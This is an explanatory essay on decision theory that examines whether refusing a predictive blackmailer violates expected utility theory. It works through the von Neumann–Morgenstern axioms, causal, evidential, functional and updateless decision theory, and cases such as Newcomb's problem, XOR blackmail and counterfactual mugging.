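# Refusing blackmail and the axioms of expected utility theory

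## The blackmail case and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when she doesn't know what the outcome will be. She gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. She then adds up the results for each option and chooses the one with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model behaviour under risk, while philosophers mostly treat it as a claim about how people ought to choose. Frank Ramsey worked out a version of its foundations in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in their 1944 book on game theory, where they derived the theory from a short list of conditions on preference, called axioms.

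Some decision theories advise a blackmail victim to refuse even when paying is cheap and refusing is ruinous, on the ground that people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Critics reply that this advice violates expected utility theory. Some defenders of refusal hold that it obeys the theory once one compares whole rules of conduct instead of single acts, while others hold that a rational agent need not satisfy the theory's axioms. To judge between these positions, one needs to know what the theory requires, and the slogan "maximise expected utility" is only a partial statement of it.

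### The case

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a victim who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public, and who can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again.

Suppose a blackmailer has discovered a woman's secret. He predicts how she would respond to a threat and then decides whether to make one. If he makes none, she loses nothing. If he threatens and she pays, she loses 10 and the secret stays safe. If he threatens and she refuses, he always exposes her, and she loses 100.

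| | Chance of a threat | Utility if a threat comes | Utility if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | 0.99 | −10 | 0 |
| She would refuse | 0.01 | −100 | 0 |

This makes him a responsive blackmailer, meaning he threatens only or mostly the people he expects to pay. An unresponsive blackmailer would threaten everyone.

The blackmailer's small error rate matters because an infallible predictor would never threaten a refuser, so the question of what a refuser should do once threatened would not arise. With the error, it does arise, but rarely. If half of his potential victims would pay and half would refuse, one threat in a hundred goes to a refuser.

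It also matters that the victim will face only one threat in her life. Ordinarily, refusing can be worthwhile because it discourages future blackmailers, and this is not puzzling because discouraging them is a consequence of the act. Here there are no future blackmailers to discourage. The payoffs also cover everything she cares about, including shame, anger and pride. If a victim is so proud that she would rather have the secret published than pay, her payoffs are different, and we need no special theory to explain her refusal.

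### Lotteries and utilities

In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Catching a bus that may be late is a lottery, and a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with only one entry. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, calls lotteries "prospects" and treats an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

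A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁ · u(o₁) + p₂ · u(o₂) + … + pₙ · u(oₙ)

For an even chance of paying or of getting no threat, the sum is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5.

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalist economists argued that people's choices reveal only the order of their preferences. Suppose the victim would choose no threat over paying, and paying over exposure. The utilities 0, −10 and −100 fit those choices, but so do 0, −99 and −100. Someone with the first set would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of exposure to avoid paying for certain, while someone with the second would accept up to 99 per cent. If only convention favoured one set over the other, advice to maximise expected utility would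 often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out von Neumann's answer, which was to look at choices between lotteries as well as between certain outcomes. We set two utilities by convention, say 0 for no threat and −100 for exposure, and find the risk of exposure that the victim considers exactly as bad as paying. If she is indifferent between paying for certain and a lottery with a 0.1 chance of exposure and a 0.9 chance of no threat, paying has the same utility as that lottery, which is −10.

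The 10 in "paying costs 10" represents only which risks she would accept in place of the payment, not an amount of money or distress. The zero and the unit are conventional, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting exposure at 0, paying at 0.9 and no threat at 1 would leave every comparison of expected utilities unchanged.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for giving up one of the axioms, warns against a common confusion between two meanings of "utility". Economists also use the word for a function that merely ranks outcomes that involve no risk, and readers who confuse the two meanings think that maximising expected utility means averaging how good each outcome feels. The utilities in the formula already include the agent's attitude to risk, because her choices among risky options determine them.

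### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what conditions an agent's preferences among lotteries must meet for this method of measurement to work. Pegg's short encyclopedia entry *Independence Axiom* states these conditions roughly as follows. The examples from the blackmail case are added here.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. The victim can compare a certain payment with a one-in-five risk of exposure (she prefers the payment, at −10 against −20).
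- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C. She would rather receive no threat than pay, and rather pay than suffer exposure, so she would rather receive no threat than suffer exposure.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, then she prefers a chance p of A and otherwise C to the same chance p of B and otherwise C, whatever C is. Since she prefers paying to exposure, she prefers an even chance of paying or of no threat to an even chance of exposure or of no threat.
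- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. For the victim, a 0.1 chance of exposure, with no threat otherwise, is exactly as good as paying.

Completeness is a strong assumption because it rules out a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose her good name or her house, and who stays undecided even when a little money is added to one side. She is not indifferent, because if she were, the extra money would settle the matter. Continuity rules out a victim who finds exposure so dreadful that she would pay to remove any chance of it, however tiny.

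Independence is the most important of the four axioms here. *On The Independence Axiom* describes it as the idea that a preference between two gambles should depend only on where they differ. In the example above, both lotteries include the same even chance of no threat. If we replaced that shared outcome with a second secret coming out, or with a holiday, the axiom would still require her to prefer the lottery that includes paying. The axiom directly compares two lotteries only when they offer A and B with the same probability p.

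*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction. Some lotteries are compound, meaning that they have further lotteries as prizes, as when one coin toss decides whether there will be another. Reduction says that an agent is indifferent between any two lotteries, simple or compound, that lead to the same final outcomes with the same overall probabilities. Presentations that define a lottery as a probability distribution over final outcomes already assume this, so they need only four axioms. Either way, the order in which the uncertainties resolve does not affect the agent's ranking. The axioms relate preferences that an agent holds at one time. They do not specify what she should do as she receives news, which will matter here because a blackmail threat is news.

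Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The blackmail case shows why the result holds. In the earlier lottery, the victim has an even chance of paying or of no threat. By continuity, paying is exactly as good for her as a 0.9 chance of no threat and a 0.1 chance of exposure. By independence, she can swap one for the other inside the larger lottery without making it better or worse. By reduction, the result is a lottery that gives no threat with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and exposure with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to one with some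 chance of exposure and no threat otherwise, and of two such lotteries she prefers the one with the smaller chance of exposure. The expected utility of the original lottery is that chance multiplied by −100, which here is −5.

The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some function. It leaves open whether she calculates anything and whether a rational person must have such preferences. To derive a norm from the theorem, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds two premises: that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the function in the theorem is her true utility function. Both are philosophical claims that someone may reject. The usual argument for the first uses money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent who violates the axioms to pay for something she could have kept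 for free, even though she foresees every offer.

### Policies, and two theories about acts

The axioms govern how an agent ranks lotteries, but they do not determine which lottery each act corresponds to. The correspondence is usually clear, but decision theorists disagree about it when someone has predicted the agent's choice.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected results, given what she now knows. She considers how probable each outcome would be if she performed the act, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the best expectation when she treats her performing it as evidence about the world, including things she cannot influence. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses, both theories recommend maximising expected utility,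 but they use different probabilities to calculate it.

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which EDT and CDT disagree. A predictor has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take a second, transparent box containing £1,000. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right and values only money. EDT then gives taking only the closed box an expected value of £950,000 (0.95 × 1,000,000), and taking both £51,000 (0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000). CDT recommends taking both, because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and taking the second box adds £1,000 whatever the closed box holds.

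In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe EDT and CDT as the leading theories of rational action, argue that both face counterexamples, and propose a rival, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that has the best expected result, taking into account every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure. According to Schwarz, FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer. The blackmailer's forecast depends on how the victim decides, so an FDT agent treats the forecast as something her decision influences.

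A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does after each thing she might observe. The victim has a decision to make only if she observes a threat, so she has two policies to compare, "pay if he threatens" and "refuse if he threatens". The blackmailer's prediction makes the chance of a threat depend on her policy, so each policy has its own lottery over the three outcomes. We can ask which act is best after the threat has arrived, or which policy is best before anyone knows whether it will. Much of the dispute is over which of these questions she must answer under expected utility theory.

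### What "violates expected utility theory" can mean

The charge against the refuser has at least three readings, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

The objection may be to the act of refusing, on the grounds that it has lower expected utility than paying, given what the victim now knows. Schwarz has this in mind when he says of the threatened victim that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". On this view, she should compare −10 for paying with −100 for refusing. Nobody disputes the two payoffs, but there is disagreement about whether they are the expectations she should compare, or whether the way she decides still bears on possibilities that the threat seems to have ruled out. This objection also applies only to her act, not to her preferences. A person who ranks every lottery impeccably may still panic and pick the worse of two options.

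Expected utility theory, as *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, is a structural requirement on preferences over prospects. It constrains how several preferences fit together, so no single choice can violate transitivity or independence. To show that the refuser violates independence, a critic has to produce three lotteries A, B and C and a probability p, and show that she prefers A to B but does not prefer the mixture of A with C to the matching mixture of B with C. Schwarz comes close to asking for this when he writes, as a referee, that he would like to see which of the preference norms behind CDT the proponents of FDT reject. His request is reasonable, since a low score for the act does not by itself identify a violated axiom.

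It is hard to show that no utility function fits her behaviour, though this is the strongest-sounding accusation. A single refusal fits any utility function that ranks exposure above paying. A longer record of choices could rule out every utility function, but only if the critic and the refuser agree on what the outcomes are. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses John Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would choose the mountains over home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay home when the mountains are on offer. These preferences seem circular, but they are not if staying home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome.

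The same kind of redescription can explain away any apparent violation, and *On The Independence Axiom* objects that an axiom compatible with every possible pattern of choice forbids nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees that redescription must be limited and proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This gives the accusation of a violation some force again, but it requires a view about what a person may rationally care about before the formal test can be applied. In the blackmail case, the stipulated payoffs partly limit redescription. The refuser cannot say that exposure after a brave stand is better than plain exposure, because the −100 already includes whatever the bravery is worth to her.

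The word "behaviour" also raises a difficulty. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes preference as a disposition to choose from preference as a ranking by the agent's current beliefs and desires, and concludes that von Neumann's method at best recovers utilities from preferences in the second sense. If preference is a disposition to choose, the victim who refuses prefers exposure to paying, and the utilities that fit her conduct differ from those in the table. If it is a ranking, she can consider exposure far worse than paying and still refuse, because she is acting on a policy. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* holds that such an agent still has a numerical utility function and still obeys independence when she chooses her policy, but that her function is defined over different things from a CDT agent's.

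## The view that refusing violates expected utility theory

Most critics of refusal object to the act of refusing. Once the blackmailer has made his threat, the victim can only pay, with a utility of −10, or refuse, with a utility of −100. She would have preferred never to hear from him, but neither option can bring that about. Both outcomes are certain, so their expected utilities are just their utilities, and refusing leaves her 90 worse off than paying.

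### Donald, Stormy and the one-dollar payment

In Schwarz's example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is considering blackmail. If he refuses and exposes her, the public learns about both the blackmail and the indiscretion, so both of them suffer. Paying hush money would be better for him, and Stormy knows this, so she has a good reason to blackmail him. If Donald were irrational, he would expose her anyway. If Stormy knew that, she would leave him alone, and he would be better off. On the standard view, which Schwarz shares, exposing her would still be the wrong choice.

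Even in Schwarz's one-dollar version, FDT recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has received it. When a reader pressed him, he stated his premise that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

Schwarz's two clarifications, that the blackmailer is fallible and that the victim will face no similar situation again, each rule out an easy reply. One commenter had argued that an FDT agent could never receive the threat at all, and that losing in an impossible situation does not count against a theory. Schwarz answered that he had meant all his cases to involve fallible predictors. If the victim expected further threats, they could defend refusing as a way to avoid later losses. For example, if paying once invited twenty more demands at 10 each, the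 victim would lose 210 in total by paying and 100 by refusing, so even CDT would recommend refusing.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the same thought into a general principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. The principle is much weaker than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since it covers only choices without risk, but it is enough to rule out refusing in our case. MacAskill responds to the objection that nobody is ever entirely certain by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. Here near-certainty is more than enough, since paying has higher expected utility than refusing as long as the chance of exposure after a refusal is above 0.1.

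His test case is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, predicted that the agent would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left and explained this in a note. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb there.

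A commenter pointed out that the predictor worked by simulating the agent, but MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, so a real bomb would mean that the predictor had erred, and even a theory that compares whole policies would recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, restates the case so that the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Bomb then has the same structure as blackmail. The agent's policy made the bad news very unlikely, but the bad news has come anyway, and following the policy now means accepting by far the worse of two known results.

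### Situations that reward irrationality

Critics of refusing have to explain why people who would refuse, and who therefore seldom receive threats, often end up better off. The standard explanation comes from the debate over Newcomb's problem, where people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, argued in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis quotes them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* and adds that the people who took both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose.

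The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Blackmailers do not threaten people they expect to refuse. But a victim who pays has not turned down a chance to avoid the threat, because she had already been threatened when she made her choice.

*Riches and Rationality* sets out part of this debate as a dialogue, in which a character called Erica argues that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If one ends up richer, she argues, this counts against the other's rationality only if they faced the same choice. By this standard we cannot compare a refuser who never received a threat with a payer who did, because they had different evidence. We can compare a refuser and a payer who both received threats, and the payer does better by 90. Defenders of refusal want to average over the people who received no threat as well.

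Derek Parfit gave the best-known example involving a threat in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one after another unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. MacAskill draws the same distinction for blackmail, saying that an act can be irrational even though it results from the disposition it is rational to have.

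A commenter suggested to Schwarz that the victim needs only a reputation for irrationality. Schwarz agreed that the reputation helps but thought that in these cases it would also be better to be irrational and always to have been so. If the victim merely pretends that she would refuse, a blackmailer who predicts reliably foresees that she will pay, and he threatens her.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that some situations reward bad ways of deciding. Their example is a predictor who enriches only agents who always pick the alphabetically first action. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay on Parfit's side of the debate, describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low minimum. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is such a case. Its predictor responds to what the agent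 will do, however she decides, and she need only predictably take one box to get the money. Our blackmailer likewise cares only about whether the victim would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that saying a problem rewards irrationality begs the question when the parties disagree about which act is rational.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes.

The doctrine of rewarded irrationality explains how refusers could do well even if refusing is irrational, but it gives no reason to believe that refusing is irrational. Critics need an independent principle, such as Guaranteed Payoffs, to support that claim.

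### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Game theorists have a similar complaint about refusal, which also involves the blackmailer's payoffs. Suppose he gains 10 if she pays and loses 20 if she refuses, because exposing her also reveals him as a blackmailer. In each cell of the table, his payoff comes first and hers second.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens | 10, −10 | −20, −100 |
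| He makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where he or she might have to move. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only his or her own. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, he threatens and she would pay. He would be 10 worse off if he made no threat, and she would be 90 worse off if she refused. In the other, he makes no threat and she would refuse. He would be 20 worse off if he threatened, and she cannot improve on 0 because her strategy has no effect unless he threatens. Refusal can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium.

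Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in the 1960s, is a stricter condition. In a game like this one, where each player sees all earlier moves, a subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point on. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. Here the threat opens a subgame in which only the victim moves, and she gets −10 by paying and −100 by refusing. Refusing is not an equilibrium of that subgame, so the equilibrium without a threat is not subgame perfect. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the blackmailer threatens and the victim pays. Game theorists would say that her plan to refuse is not credible, because she would have no reason to carry it out.

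Refusal looks even worse if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he threatens by accident one time in a hundred, whatever her strategy. She then loses 1 on average by refusing (0.01 × 100) and 0.1 by paying, so refusal is no longer her best reply even before the game starts. Refusal could be better only if it made a threat less likely, and the definition of Nash equilibrium excludes that possibility by holding his strategy fixed while she considers changing hers. A defender of refusal will object that a predictor's behaviour doesn't stay fixed.

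The verdict also depends on the assumption that exposure follows a refusal automatically. If the blackmailer had to decide after a refusal whether to expose the victim, and would lose 20 by exposing her and nothing by walking away, he would walk away. She would therefore refuse, and he would gain nothing by threatening her. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays, and that the blackmailer cannot stop. Subgame perfection favours paying only when the blackmailer has committed to exposure after a refusal and the victim has not committed to refusing.

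### XOR blackmail

So far we have treated "expected utility theory" as a single theory with a single verdict. A case called XOR blackmail shows that it is not. Levinstein and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

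- there are no termites, and she will pay;
- there are termites, and she will not pay.

("XOR" means "exactly one of the two" in logic.) She receives the letter, which explains all this, and must decide whether to pay.

We assume that utility equals dollars and that the predictor is infallible. EDT evaluates each act using the probability of termites given that she has the letter and performs that act. That probability is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses.

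EU(pay) = 0 × (−1,001,000) + 1 × (−1,000) = −1,000

EU(refuse) = 1 × (−1,000,000) + 0 × 0 = −1,000,000

EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT holds the chance of termites fixed, because paying a letter-writer does nothing to a house. Call that chance p.

EU(pay) = p × (−1,001,000) + (1 − p) × (−1,000) = −1,000,000p − 1,000

EU(refuse) = p × (−1,000,000) + (1 − p) × 0 = −1,000,000p

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so CDT recommends refusing.

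Levinstein and Soares consider the case fatal to EDT, since a willingness to pay does not make infestations rarer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives an earlier version, in which a trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher demands $100 million by the same kind of message. EDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a program that pays will receive the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 per cent of the time. Its expected loss before any message arrives is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for a program that refuses.

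In XOR blackmail, unlike ordinary blackmail, the letter contains no threat. The sender cannot cause termites and does not claim to. In Mechanical Blackmail, where the harm depends on the payment, EDT and CDT agree.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | pay | pay | refuse |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |

A critic can fairly point to the first row, where both leading theories recommend against refusing. That is the case that matters, so their disagreement over termites doesn't help the refuser. But the critic is relying on something that EDT and CDT share, which need not be expected utility theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares count all three theories as expected utility theories. The theories differ in their methods for working out what would happen if the agent performed an act. Soares and Fallenstein likewise hold that maximising expected utility does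 not determine the best act until we specify such a method.

### Before or after the threat

EDT and CDT both have the victim update on the threat, so that she stops giving weight to the possibility that there was none, and then compare her acts. Defenders of refusal say that critics take this updating for granted. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's essay, objects that the essay describes Bomb from an updated perspective, with the bomb already in view. The description mentions a predictor and an error rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it and then judge them by the probabilities that held at that earlier stage. On this view, Guaranteed Payoffs is not a neutral constraint, because it applies only after the agent has discarded the other possibilities.

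Soares and Fallenstein offer a way to make refusal seem less strange. The blackmailer decides whether to make a threat by predicting how the victim would respond to it. A victim who refuses acts as if she could not tell whether she was facing a real threat or was only part of his prediction. Schwarz rejected a version of this argument that a commenter passed on to him. He wrote that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood the argument but saw no reason to think it bears on rational choice.

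He also concedes that neither side can establish its judgement "from neutral premises". He thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. His other objections, to the formal basis of FDT, do not settle the question either, since someone could refuse blackmail without accepting that theory. Both sides could accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but these concern preferences held at one time, and the dispute is over whether the victim should choose by the probabilities she had before the threat or those she has after it. A critic who accuses her of violating expected utility theory is also assuming that she should use the later probabilities. That assumption is very plausible, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why the agent in Bomb should take the left box.

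## The view that refusing maximises expected utility over policies

Defenders of refusal compare the victim's two policies by the probabilities that held before the threat. With the chances we gave the blackmailer at the start, the policies are worth:

EU(policy of paying) = 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 0 = −9.9

EU(policy of refusing) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 0 = −1

A refuser who is threatened loses ten times as much as a payer who is threatened, but a payer is ninety-nine times as likely to be threatened. The policy of refusing therefore has the higher expected utility, by 8.9.

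### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose the blackmailer forecasts correctly with probability q, whether the victim's policy is to pay or to refuse, and threatens exactly the people he expects to pay. A payer then receives a threat with probability q, and a refuser with probability 1 − q.

EU(policy of paying) = −10q

EU(policy of refusing) = −100(1 − q)

Refusing is better if 100(1 − q) < 10q, which simplifies to q > 10/11, or about 0.909.

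| Accuracy q | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | −50 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −10 |
| 10/11 | −9.09 | −9.09 |
| 0.95 | −9.5 | −5 |
| 0.99 | −9.9 | −1 |

If the victim loses c by paying and h by being exposed, the same steps give an accuracy threshold of h/(h + c), so when the demand is small, refusing is the better policy only against a very accurate blackmailer. In Schwarz's example the demand is $1. If ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Schwarz calls him extremely reliable but gives no figure. If his accuracy is below the threshold, a defender of refusal would agree with Schwarz that the victim should pay.

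### From the policy to the act

A critic can accept all of these calculations. Before the blackmailer makes his forecast, even a CDT agent would like to bind herself to refuse, because doing so would cause him to forecast a refusal. She would give as much as 8.9 for the chance, and just as much to have someone burn her post unread, since a victim who never sees a demand cannot meet it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it counts against a theory of rational choice if its followers want to bind themselves or avoid information. They conclude that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. The critic replies that the victim did not bind herself, and that it is too late to do so once the threat has come.

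To make their conclusion more attractive, Yudkowsky and Soares use a case of Parfit's in which the policy requires only a small sacrifice. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, though he will be unable to enforce this. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. An agent who knows that she will keep it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

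An agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Many people think the agent should pay even once she is safely in the city. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that the case has moral overtones, because the driver has saved the agent's life. Someone who thinks she should pay out of gratitude need not think that a blackmail victim should accept ruin.

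### How functional decision theory reaches refusal

FDT builds the policy calculation into the rule for choosing an act, so that the agent needs no separate commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a formula that they take EDT, CDT and FDT to share:

EU(a) = P(a ↪ o₁; x) · u(o₁) + … + P(a ↪ oₙ; x) · u(oₙ)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that outcome o would come about if she did a after observing x. The hooked arrow stands for "if I did this", and each theory interprets it differently. If V is the utility of whatever outcome results, and E(V | …) is its expected value given what follows the bar, the theories tell the agent to choose the act a with the highest value of:

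- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, with the act added to the evidence. CDT uses the do operation from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. This operation sets the act to a, recalculates everything the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged.

FDT uses the same operation on a different variable. The variable, FDT(P, G, x), is the output of the agent's decision procedure given probabilities P, a dependency graph G and observation x. Changing this output changes everything that depends on it, including other people's forecasts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In their terms, the two displays "subjunctively depend"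 on the same function. An FDT agent ignores similarities that are only coincidental, such as both calculators being pink.

The observation also enters the formulas differently. In EDT and CDT, the agent conditions on OBS = x, so she updates on the threat. In FDT, x appears only in the name of the variable. The threat therefore determines which output she varies (what her procedure does when it receives a threat), but it doesn't change her probabilities.

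If the victim's procedure outputs "pay" when she is threatened, the blackmailer probably foresees this and threatens her, so her expected utility is −9.9. If it outputs "refuse", he probably foresees that and leaves her alone, so her expected utility is −1. She therefore refuses, even though she knows that refusing will lose her 100 this time.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer a version in which the agent varies her whole policy at once. As far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

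Schwarz complains that parts of their paper present all this as a claim about what would happen if the victim refused. In ordinary English, if she refused, the blackmailer would expose her. FDT evaluates refusal mostly by considering situations in which nobody threatens her, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz recommends stating the theory as a rule for evaluating an act by supposing that FDT outputs it, as the third formula does. This makes the theory clearer, but also makes it more obvious that an FDT agent is no longer asking what her act would bring about.

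### Mechanical Blackmail

In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. The blackmailer does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she predicts perfectly, an agent who would pay loses $1,000 and an agent who would refuse loses nothing. FDT therefore recommends refusing.

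Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. The agent then expects to lose 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 if she is a refuser and $1,000 if she is a payer, so FDT still recommends refusing. They say that FDT would recommend paying if the chance of error were 0.011 per cent. This must be a slip, because 0.00011 × 1,000,000 is only $110. They probably meant 0.11 per cent, which gives $1,100. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Above that rate an FDT agent pays, so FDT does not recommend defying every blackmailer.

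In this example, the blackmailer makes mistakes only about refusers. If she were equally likely to be wrong about payers, the general formula would give a break-even error rate of 0.0999 per cent, which is practically the same.

Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version, called Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will crash the market and cost him and a trading program at least $150 million each, unless the program wires him $100 million within a day. He is very averse to risk and releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. Soares and Fallenstein assume that he predicts perfectly, but refusing is the better policy against anyone who predicts correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, because the demand is two-thirds of the damage and the threshold is therefore 150/250.

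### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the ideas that an agent should choose a policy before taking any observation into account, and that she should treat that choice as fixing what her algorithm does wherever it runs, including inside a predictor's model of her.

A case called counterfactual mugging isolates the first idea. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor has explained all this, and the agent will never meet him again.

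EU(policy of paying) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

EU(policy of refusing) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

UDT recommends paying. So does the FDT formula, because it does not condition on the coin having landed tails. CDT and EDT do, so they compare losing $100 with losing nothing and recommend refusing.

Counterfactual mugging is harder for a defender of policies than blackmail is. A blackmail victim who refuses can say that people like her seldom receive threats. In counterfactual mugging, payers and refusers hear the request equally often, and payers benefit only if the coin lands the other way, which the agent knows it didn't. A defender of paying can say that the agent would have accepted the arrangement before the toss, and that neither her tastes nor her understanding of it has changed since. But if the request were for a hand instead of $100, many people who would have agreed in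 advance would no longer feel bound by that hypothetical agreement. Whether an agent following UDT pays also depends on her prior. She would refuse if it already included the result of the toss.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy cannot do worse than updating first and then choosing an act. Updating on every observation and then picking the best act is itself a policy, so an agent who compares all policies can adopt it whenever it is best, whereas an agent who always updates first cannot follow every policy. The argument is correct if "worse" means lower expected utility by the probabilities the agent had before her observations, but critics of refusal reject that measure.

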